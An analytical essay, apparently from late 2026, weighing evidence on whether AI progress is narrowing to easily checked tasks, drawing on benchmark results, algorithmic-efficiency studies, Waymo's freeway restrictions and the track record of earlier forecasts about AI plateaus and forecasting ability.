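The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the 13-fold trend from 2023. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on AIME problems to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Even the lowest of these rates is fast compared with most technologies.

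Better chips explain only part of the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. The cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year, which amounts to more than 37-fold in 17 months. Most of the saving must therefore come from smaller models, better training and more efficient software.

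Lu argues that progress along the scaling curve depends on such efficiency gains. He models a developer that spends the same physical resources on training every year, and assumes a scaling exponent of 0.063. Over ten years, the reducible loss falls by 14 percent if efficiency never improves, 25 percent if it doubles every two years, and 31 percent if it doubles every 16 months. Even rapid efficiency gains reduce loss only modestly, so developers have also increased their spending.

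### Whether efficiency gains need large training runs

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A developer of any size could exploit such gains if they applied equally to small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

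The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with scale, because transformers had a larger exponent. Suppose two methods perform equally well with one unit of compute, and their reducible loss then falls with exponents of 0.06 and 0.09. With 100 units, the second method matches what the first achieves with 1,000, so it needs a tenth of the compute. With 10,000 units, it matches what the first achieves with a million, so it needs a hundredth.

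Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to the compute of large 2023 models and estimated a total gain from better algorithms of about 3,360-fold. Transformers and the 2022 advice on balancing model size and training text accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The transformer changed the exponent, which weakens Ord's view that better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing how steeply it rises. But the changed exponent also means that a developer needs a lot of compute to benefit, and that a small trial may fail to reveal a valuable idea.

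The estimate for 2023 extrapolates far beyond these experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights. It is also sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which few researchers have studied at scale. The 2020 paper was wrong partly because it generalised from small models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses compute estimates and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression separates the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. An increase of that size would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, and a score of 90 percent to 95 percent.

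Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The best model near the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best one near the start, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers.

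This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found the largest efficiency gains in the largest runs, but much of the conflict arises because the studies cover different periods. Nearly all the models in the later study were already transformers, so the switch to transformers, the biggest gain that depended on scale, had happened before the period it covers. Its regression also gives each developer and period a single efficiency multiplier for all sizes, so it could not have detected a gain that grew with scale.

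Neil Thompson co-wrote both papers, which conclude that progress at the frontier may slow if compute stops growing. However, Mertens and colleagues counted only weights and training tokens, which leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. Their data also end just as such models were becoming common.

### What developers need and what users need

A frontier training run now needs conditions that few organisations can supply. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum post, expected AI companies to have individual campuses, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, that use one gigawatt by 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. A run that used a whole one-gigawatt campus for 100 days would consume 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, enough to supply more than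 200,000 American homes for a year.

At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $144 million, which is small next to developers' total spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. The bill covers research and service to customers as well as training, so no single training run cost that much. Access to chips also differs greatly between countries. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

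As with chips, producing AI models requires increasingly specialised conditions, but people can still use them in a wide range of settings. Someone with a cheap phone and an internet connection can question a model that took a gigawatt data-centre campus to train.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's data centre. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. This fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that efficiency gains matter most below the frontier. The lag may be longer in practice if small models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

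The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier advances by 10 points a year on some index, a model that is a year behind trails by 10 points. If the frontier speeds up to 20 points a year and the lag stays at a year, the gap doubles. Claim C (widening gap) could therefore hold for AI even if ordinary users never wait longer for a model that matches an earlier frontier model.

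## Measurements of AI systems on easily checked and on open-ended work

Current AI systems do best when the goal is clear, the inputs are complete and answers are easy to check. All of this is true of a formal proof, but none of it may be true of redesigning a company's website, because clients often don't know what they want until they see it.

Almost every technology works better under good conditions, so finding that AI systems do too does not by itself support claim B (narrowing). If the claim is right, the margin by which models do better on easily checked tasks than on open-ended ones should grow with each new generation. Testing this requires scores for both kinds of task on at least two dates.

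Even then, the answer can depend on the arithmetic, as these invented scores show.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on easily checked tasks | 60% | 90% | |
| Success on open-ended tasks | 5% | 30% | |
| Difference between the success rates | 55 points | 60 points | Wider |
| Ratio of the success rates | 12 | 3 | Narrower |
| Ratio of the failure rates | 2.4 | 7 | Wider |

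A benchmark's maximum score can also distort the margin between easily checked and open-ended tasks. Once a model gets nearly every easily checked task right, the difference in points can only shrink.

As with speed records, it also helps to keep the performance fixed and ask whether the conditions it needs have become wider or narrower.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

AI has advanced most dramatically in mathematics. In mid-2025 its most prominent result was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, either by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal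 models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

AI does not seem to search mainly for counterexamples, which are often easy to check. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Counts of solved problems leave out the failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and in October published results on 372. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. Complete proofs exist for 42 percent of the 372 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

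A model that succeeds 6 percent of the time is extremely valuable in mathematics, because a checker can discard the failures with little effort, whereas a worker with that success rate would be useless in most jobs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
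|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An automatic checker lets a user run 100 attempts and keep one that passes, without anyone having to inspect them all. A model may repeat the same mistake, so real attempts are not independent and the benefit is smaller than the table suggests.

The table also implies that easy checking helps most when a model usually fails, so the benefit on any given task shrinks as the model improves. A performance gap that arises this way would close on old tasks and reopen on harder ones, rather than permanently restricting models to easily checked work.

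People can also create checks that are easy to run, as they built roads and runways. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a set of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that can recognise a correct solution even though nobody knows one yet. Writing these programs takes a lot of work, and the main cost is paying the mathematicians who do it.

As AI has improved at mathematics, some of the conditions it needs have become less specialised. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, a more general DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard, reading the problems in ordinary English and finishing within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit.

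### Physics with a numerical answer

Few sciences have anything like a proof checker, but numerical answers are also easy to mark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. The problems require adapting a known method to a new case, and none is a major open question.

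The organisers had to do some work to make the answers easy to check. One physicist's problem asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The answer was a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so they supplied values for the axion's mass and speed and for several properties of the material, and asked for a number.

They then tested five AI agents, each a language model with software that lets it use tools. Every agent tried the problems once with web access and once without it.

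| Agent's model | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

This is a small direct test of claim B, because web access is an operating condition. The strongest agents did not lose the most without the web, as they should have if better models depended more on favourable conditions. The differences are small enough to be chance, since each agent ran only once under each condition. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the models have memorised much of the physics literature and no longer need to look it up.

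No agent solved the only problem that GPT-6 Astra missed when it had web access. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the wording was slightly loose. Researchers often have to work from imprecise information, so the failure may be a sign of a wider weakness, but a single problem isn't enough to establish that.

The organisers at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong. When the experts rechecked them, they found mistakes in their own solutions and accepted Astra's answers. Errors in the answer key can make scores wrong even on easily checked work.

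A calculation of this kind comes late in a research project, after somebody has chosen a question worth asking and turned it into something that can be calculated. If the calculation is too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler problem that is equally interesting. Chandra and colleagues say, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at changing direction like this, and that agents asked for new problems dwell on details a person might find dull.

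Agents also take longer on complete research projects than on single calculations. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra worked for an average of 1.7 hours per run at its highest setting. The average cost was $26.91 per run, compared with $2.33 per problem in *TheoPhysEval*.

### Freelance projects and research jobs

Measuring open-ended work requires people to judge it. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers in fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The final set has 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the necessary files and the finished work. Half the projects took the freelancer at least 11.5 hours.

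An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking schemes, but some designs met every listed requirement and still fell below professional standards. Agreement between evaluators on their overall judgements was above 94 percent.

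In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of a new model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3 percent for that model. The three other models with scores in its table reached 17.9 to 21.3 percent. The new model accounts for much of the rise, but even the other three scored at least seven times the best result of a year earlier.

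These projects are less messy than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with people, work whose results take time to appear, and work that evaluators could not easily view in a web browser. They also asked freelancers to supply missing files. Employees often have to find out what the client wants and track down the files, but the index tests neither skill.

A higher success rate also widens the range of jobs worth giving to an AI. Suppose a job takes a person h hours, checking the AI's version takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole job anyway. The expected time with the AI is:

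c + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h only if c is less than p × h. For a job of 11.5 hours, using an AI with a success rate of 2.5 percent saves time only if the check takes less than about 17 minutes. At 41.3 percent, the check can take up to 4 hours 45 minutes. The formula leaves out the price of the AI and assumes that the person notices every failure and can reuse nothing from a failed attempt. It still shows why quick checking matters less as models become more reliable.

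OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rise understates the improvement if they gave agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, and overstates it if they learned which tasks suit an agent.

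Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference, which means running finished models.

Whether a task is easily checked or open-ended does not explain that difference well. Programmers can usually test whether code works and time how fast it runs, so inference code should be relatively easy to check. It is probably difficult for other reasons, such as the size of the existing program or the need to fit specific chips. Both rates are also for a single month, so they show that AI performance is uneven across tasks but not whether it is becoming more uneven.

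### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving, so they are not predicting a general plateau. Their view is close to claim B, in that further gains increasingly require work that is easy to check.

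The contrast between mathematics and physics supports the view that AI systems do better on work that is easily checked. Chandra and colleagues point out that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics but have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they calculate as well as the best physicists. A mathematician can confirm a proof on a computer, but no program can confirm that a new theory describes nature. However, the experiments needed to test a theory may take years, so even a correct one from 2026 would probably not count as a breakthrough yet.

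The rise in the Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence against the chasm argument. If progress depended on easy checking, scores on work that only people can judge should have stayed low, but they rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent of freelance projects in 13 months. Mathematics also advanced enormously over the same period, and there is no common scale for judging whether going from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis is a larger step than the rise in freelance projects.

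A fairer comparison uses the same two models on several tests. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with the model that came second on freelance projects, using Anthropic's published figures.

| Test | Runner-up | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 67.7% | 74.2% | 6.5 | 20% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 87.2% | 89.3% | 2.1 | 16% |
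| Chartography (reading charts) | 64.4% | 73.4% | 9.0 | 25% |
| RoboDojo (simulated robots) | 39.4% | 64.9% | 25.5 | 42% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 61.2% | 66.1% | 4.9 | 13% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 21.3% | 41.3% | 20.0 | 25% |

If progress were narrowing to easily checked work, the largest gains should be on the exam, where each question has a fixed answer. Fable's lead in points was about three times as large on freelance projects as on the exam, though its reduction in failures was only slightly larger. The office-work results fit narrowing better, since Fable had a small lead on the marking scheme and a slightly lower rating than the runner-up on the test's other measure. A developer chose these tests to present its own product, and two models are too few to reveal a trend. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the latest gains were limited to easily checked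 tasks.

### Broad ability and transfer

The same table also offers evidence on whether AI improves across the board or in one skill at a time. Fable had the highest percentage on all six tests, as one would expect if they all depended on a single general ability. But the order of the models below it varied from test to test. For example, the model that did worst on the academic exam was better at reading charts than two models that had beaten it on the exam. Scores seem to rise together, but loosely enough that each model has its own strengths.

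Transfer between tasks matters for claim B because developers train reasoning models with automatic rewards, which require tasks that a computer can mark. Developers therefore need easily checked tasks to produce these models, but users need them only if the resulting skill stays confined to such tasks. If practising mathematics also makes a model better at planning a project, people who use it for planning may benefit from the automatic checking done during training.

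In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open-weight models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of the gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also improved the model in other fields, but training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse outside mathematics.

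Transfer therefore depends on the training method, so the widespread failure among existing models may not be permanent. But the controlled experiment used one fairly small model, and many of its other tests also had definite answers. It is stronger evidence for transfer from mathematics to science questions than for transfer to choosing a research topic or pleasing a client.

### General and specialised systems

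If skills transferred poorly between fields, developers would do better to build a separate system for each one. Such a system can use the field's own data, tools and checks, and devote all its capacity to that field. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a famous success of this kind. Chandra and colleagues note that software designed for scientific work has helped agents in mathematics, and they think it might raise scores on their physics problems too.

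General models have nevertheless caught up in some fields where specialised systems once led, as they did at the Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-6 Astra used OpenAI's ordinary coding software to solve its 49 problems in 11 areas of physics. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. The same system performed best in each area, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that higher performance requires more specialised systems.

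The two approaches also overlap, because much specialised software now consists of tools and instructions around a general model. A company that spends a year building a specialised AI may find that the next general model does the same job. Special-purpose chips likewise lost their advantage soon after release while general-purpose processors were improving quickly. If general models improved more slowly, specialised ones would become a better investment, and AI could then appear to narrow for economic reasons.

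### From the best results to ordinary use

AI results also give some support to claim C (widening gap). On the Remote Labor Index, no agent scored above 2.5 percent in October 2025, so the gap between the best and worst was at most 2.5 points. In November 2026, the best and worst of the four models in Anthropic's table were 23 points apart. People who use a weaker model are now further behind those who use the best one than they were a year earlier, even though the weaker models have improved too.

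The mathematical results are even further from everyday use. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI published in October. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, as has often happened before. If he is right, the gap between results and practical use is partly a delay, and its size in 2026 is a poor guide to the eventual benefit.

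Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do. A hospital or law firm may take years to rearrange its work around a new tool. Whenever models improved faster than institutions could adapt, the gap between what AI can do and what it does in practice would widen. This would support claim C but not claim B, much as speed limits widened the gap between the speeds of record cars and ordinary driving.

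However, more capable AI may remove some of these obstacles itself, for example by learning to use a firm's existing software so that the firm needn't replace it. That would help most with technical obstacles, and less with laws or managers' reluctance to trust a system they can't easily check.

### Where Waymo's cars may drive

Driverless taxis are useful for studying the conditions in which AI systems can operate, because companies and regulators state where the cars may go. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, in part of the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. In 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

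A year later, Waymo had 13 operating areas and had allowed freeway driving in five of them, having added Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Other reports count 15 areas. On either count, the range of places where the cars could drive had widened a great deal in six years.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective work. The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other areas. Potter's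 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt in the state that year.

Freeways are in some ways simpler than city streets, since they have no crossings and few pedestrians. The cars had trouble when the usual rules changed temporarily, because workers had closed a lane or police were holding back traffic. This resembles the fragility of Carlson and Doyle's forest, which withstands sparks where its planner expects them but burns badly when they fall elsewhere. The resemblance is loose, because nobody has shown that Waymo gave up safety at roadworks to drive better elsewhere.

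The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets, but even before the ban they could take passengers only within certain metropolitan areas, while an ordinary American driving licence is valid on public roads across the country.

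## Forecasts about AI drawn from cars and aircraft

Several writers have used the history of cars, aircraft and chips to predict how far AI will advance, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

In May 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compared AI with aircraft speeds, which rose for decades and then levelled off. He thought scaling (improving models by adding compute and data) had more likely than not already run out.

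A month later, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more cautious in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They thought scaling might continue for "a couple of orders of magnitude" (roughly another hundredfold) or might already be over. They gave airliner speeds and processor clock speeds as examples of plateaus, and attributed both to business decisions. Chip makers stopped competing on clock speed once further increases cost too much and did little for overall performance, while in aviation fuel efficiency came to matter more than speed.

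Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that a trend can stop suddenly with no earlier sign in the trend line. If so, the history of aircraft shows that AI progress could stop abruptly, but not that it had stopped by May 2024. Their more specific reason for doubt was a shortage of data. For example, they estimated that the usable speech in YouTube's roughly 150 billion minutes of video would amount to far less than the 15 trillion tokens that developers had already used to train one model.

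In November 2024, after reports that three leading developers were struggling with their newest models, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in the Taipei Times that she expected AI to slow down as airliners had, which would give businesses and regulators time to adapt.

In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor responded to the same reports in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, arguing that it was premature to declare scaling dead. They expected rapid short-term gains from models that reason longer before answering, mostly on problems with clear correct answers. Reasoning models then performed poorly as agents. On a test of reproducing results from research papers, an agent using one scored 24 percent, while the best agent, which used an ordinary model, scored 38 percent. Narayanan and colleagues thought this weakness would be fairly easy to fix.

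They also warned that making many attempts and keeping one that passes a check works only if the check is good. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are right, and a checker passes all of those and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Then only about one in six passing answers is right, however many attempts the model makes.

In his 2026 essay *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use*, Ibrahim Diallo argues that language models are approaching a "utility speed limit". He thinks GPT-4 is capable enough for most practical purposes and that more ability would add little, just as another 1,000 horsepower would not help a commuter. He expects further progress to come from making models more reliable, truthful, efficient and affordable.

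| Forecast | Prediction | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan, May 2024 | Scaling had more likely than not run out | Wrong, although OpenAI's pre-training loss improved slowly until early 2026 |
| AI as Normal Technology, June 2024 | Up to about a hundredfold more scaling, or none | "None" was wrong; the upper figure is still untested |
| Taipei Times, November 2024 | A slowdown that would give businesses and regulators time | Wrong; benchmark progress sped up |
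| Narayanan and colleagues, December 2024 | Scaling not dead; fast but uneven gains from reasoning | Largely right |
| *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use*, 2026 | GPT-4's level is enough for most uses; progress will shift to reliability and cost | Right about cost; wrong about demanding work |

The June 2024 range is hard to evaluate. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it grew about 56-fold in the following two and a half years, which is still within the range. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce human-level general AI. Nobody can test that claim now, because developers combined larger models with reinforcement learning.

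Diallo's view is reasonable for polite emails and short summaries. But the best agents of October 2025, far more capable than GPT-4, still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Newer models complete many of them, so plenty of useful work remained for better models.

A wrong forecast counts less against someone who was unsure. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Narayanan's "more likely than not" meant 60 percent, his score is 0.36, slightly worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50 percent.

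The December 2024 essay did best, and it relied mainly on how reasoning models work and what they were bad at. Five forecasts, three of them by overlapping groups of writers, are too few to show that this approach is better.

### When developers change the measure

AI developers want systems that people find useful, and a lower training loss or a higher benchmark score is only a means to that. People who forecast a plateau, however, often pick one measure and assume that developers will keep pursuing it. When larger pre-training runs brought little improvement, developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Chip designers similarly kept reducing the cost of computing after transistor density fell behind its old trend.

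This is a good reason to expect progress to continue after any one measure stops improving, but users may not get what they originally wanted. The aviation industry also changed its measure of progress, from speed to fuel efficiency. Passengers got cheaper tickets, but they could no longer cross the Atlantic in three hours once Concorde retired.

The argument can also become impossible to refute, because something is nearly always improving. A fair test requires both sides to choose a measure in advance.

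### Whether intelligence has much room left

AI progress could also plateau because intelligence itself may be close to a limit, as the AI researcher François Chollet suggested in posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith in the newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because a ball can't be rounder than a perfect sphere.

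Geometry shows how quickly such gains run out. A cube has about 24 percent more surface area than a sphere of the same volume, and a regular twenty-sided die has about 6 percent more. Reshaping the cube into the die removes most of the excess, and later improvements can remove only the remaining 6 percent.

We can't tell from the image whether human intelligence is closer to the cube or the die. Chollet thinks individual people are not quite at the limit. He agrees that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from tools.

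Small gains near a limit can also matter a great deal. Someone who gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is 90 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more testable prediction in the 2025 essay that gave AI as Normal Technology its present name. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason was irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that comes from chance and that skill cannot remove.

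The Brier score makes this precise. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 80 percent scores 0.22. Once forecasters are within ten percentage points of the truth, better judgement can improve the score only slightly. But nobody knows the true probability p for a real election, so nobody can directly measure how close forecasters are to the limit.

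### AI against the best human forecasters

AI has quickly improved at forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model in its sample. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, did better, at 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

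In *AIA Forecaster*, Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) reported a system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. In preliminary results, seventeen entries led the superforecasters on questions drawn from regular data series, such as share prices, a type of question that suits software well.

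*Not So Fast*, by the company Good Judgment, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, although teams do better. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a model could score well by copying them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute itself acknowledges that the human baseline is old, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

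The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer test. Ten professional forecasters and a group of AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

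| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap almost disappeared within about a year. Individual professionals took the top four places in summer 2026, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

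AI has also won an open contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports the first AI victory in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters. He had written a year earlier that they could not compete. He works with a company that builds such systems.

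Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting therefore still holds, but only narrowly, because AI has matched trained teams without clearly beating them. The two would perform about equally if both were near the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if AI were overtaking people and happened to be passing them in 2026. The next few seasons should help to distinguish between these explanations.

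*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) offers some evidence for a limit. None of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August 2026 reliably beat the market prices they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. But a real advantage over the market could be too small to detect with the questions available, and the prices already combine many people's knowledge.

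*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to assume humans have reached that limit. In 1980, people might have thought that professional pundits were as accurate as forecasters could be. Researchers later identified superforecasters, who did better, and then found ways of combining many forecasts that did better still. The paper also argues that there is no reason to expect evolution to have given humans the best possible forecasting ability.

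This history is a good argument against treating the current record as a limit. It doesn't show how much higher performance can go, because each of those improvements could have been smaller than the one before.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes tools and training, so they did not mean a biological limit. They add that irreducible error can fall, for example when polling improves. They argue that forecasting is unlike chess, where an enormous amount of calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage. This clarification makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, because human teams may improve by using AI themselves.

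Ordinary forecasting questions may also be the easiest kind for AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these. Policy decisions usually depend on conditional questions.

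### Copying and speed

Even if Chollet is right, AI could bring large gains. Smith points out in Noahpinion that the number of human minds depends on birth rates, while a company can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres.

Smith's second argument concerns skills that nobody has written down. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines using knowledge spread across many employees, each of whom knows different tricks. Smith suggests that an AI could study recordings from workers and sensors throughout a factory and propose improvements far faster than people could. This would depend more on handling data quickly than on unusual intelligence.

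Smith also thinks AI might exploit patterns too complex for people to understand, as it already does with language. This idea is more speculative, because some complex systems may have no usable patterns.

Making more copies can have diminishing returns too. A million copies of one excellent researcher may all try the same ideas, and experiments in the physical world still take time. Copying is therefore most valuable where work divides into many separate tasks.

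### How well analogies predict

Kesten Green, a psychologist of forecasting, and Scott Armstrong, a marketing scholar, published a test of forecasting by analogy in 2007. They described eight real conflicts to experts and asked what the people involved had decided. Experts who used their judgement alone were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

Other experts used structured analogies. They listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived the forecast from their answers, which made it harder for an expert to favour a convenient case. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, rising to 60 percent for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

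Conflicts differ too much from technologies for these percentages to transfer to AI. But the method shows a weakness in comparisons that rely only on airliners and clock speeds, which are famous examples because their progress stalled. In AI Impacts' broader set of technology histories, progress resumed after most plateaus. Someone who suspected in 2024 that AI had stalled would have had reason to expect a pause rather than a permanent stop.

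Extending a trend has sometimes produced accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's projection for AI forecasters was off by only a few months. AI as Normal Technology also credits Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, with predicting in 2021, with striking accuracy, how the technology would develop over the next five years, although his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong.

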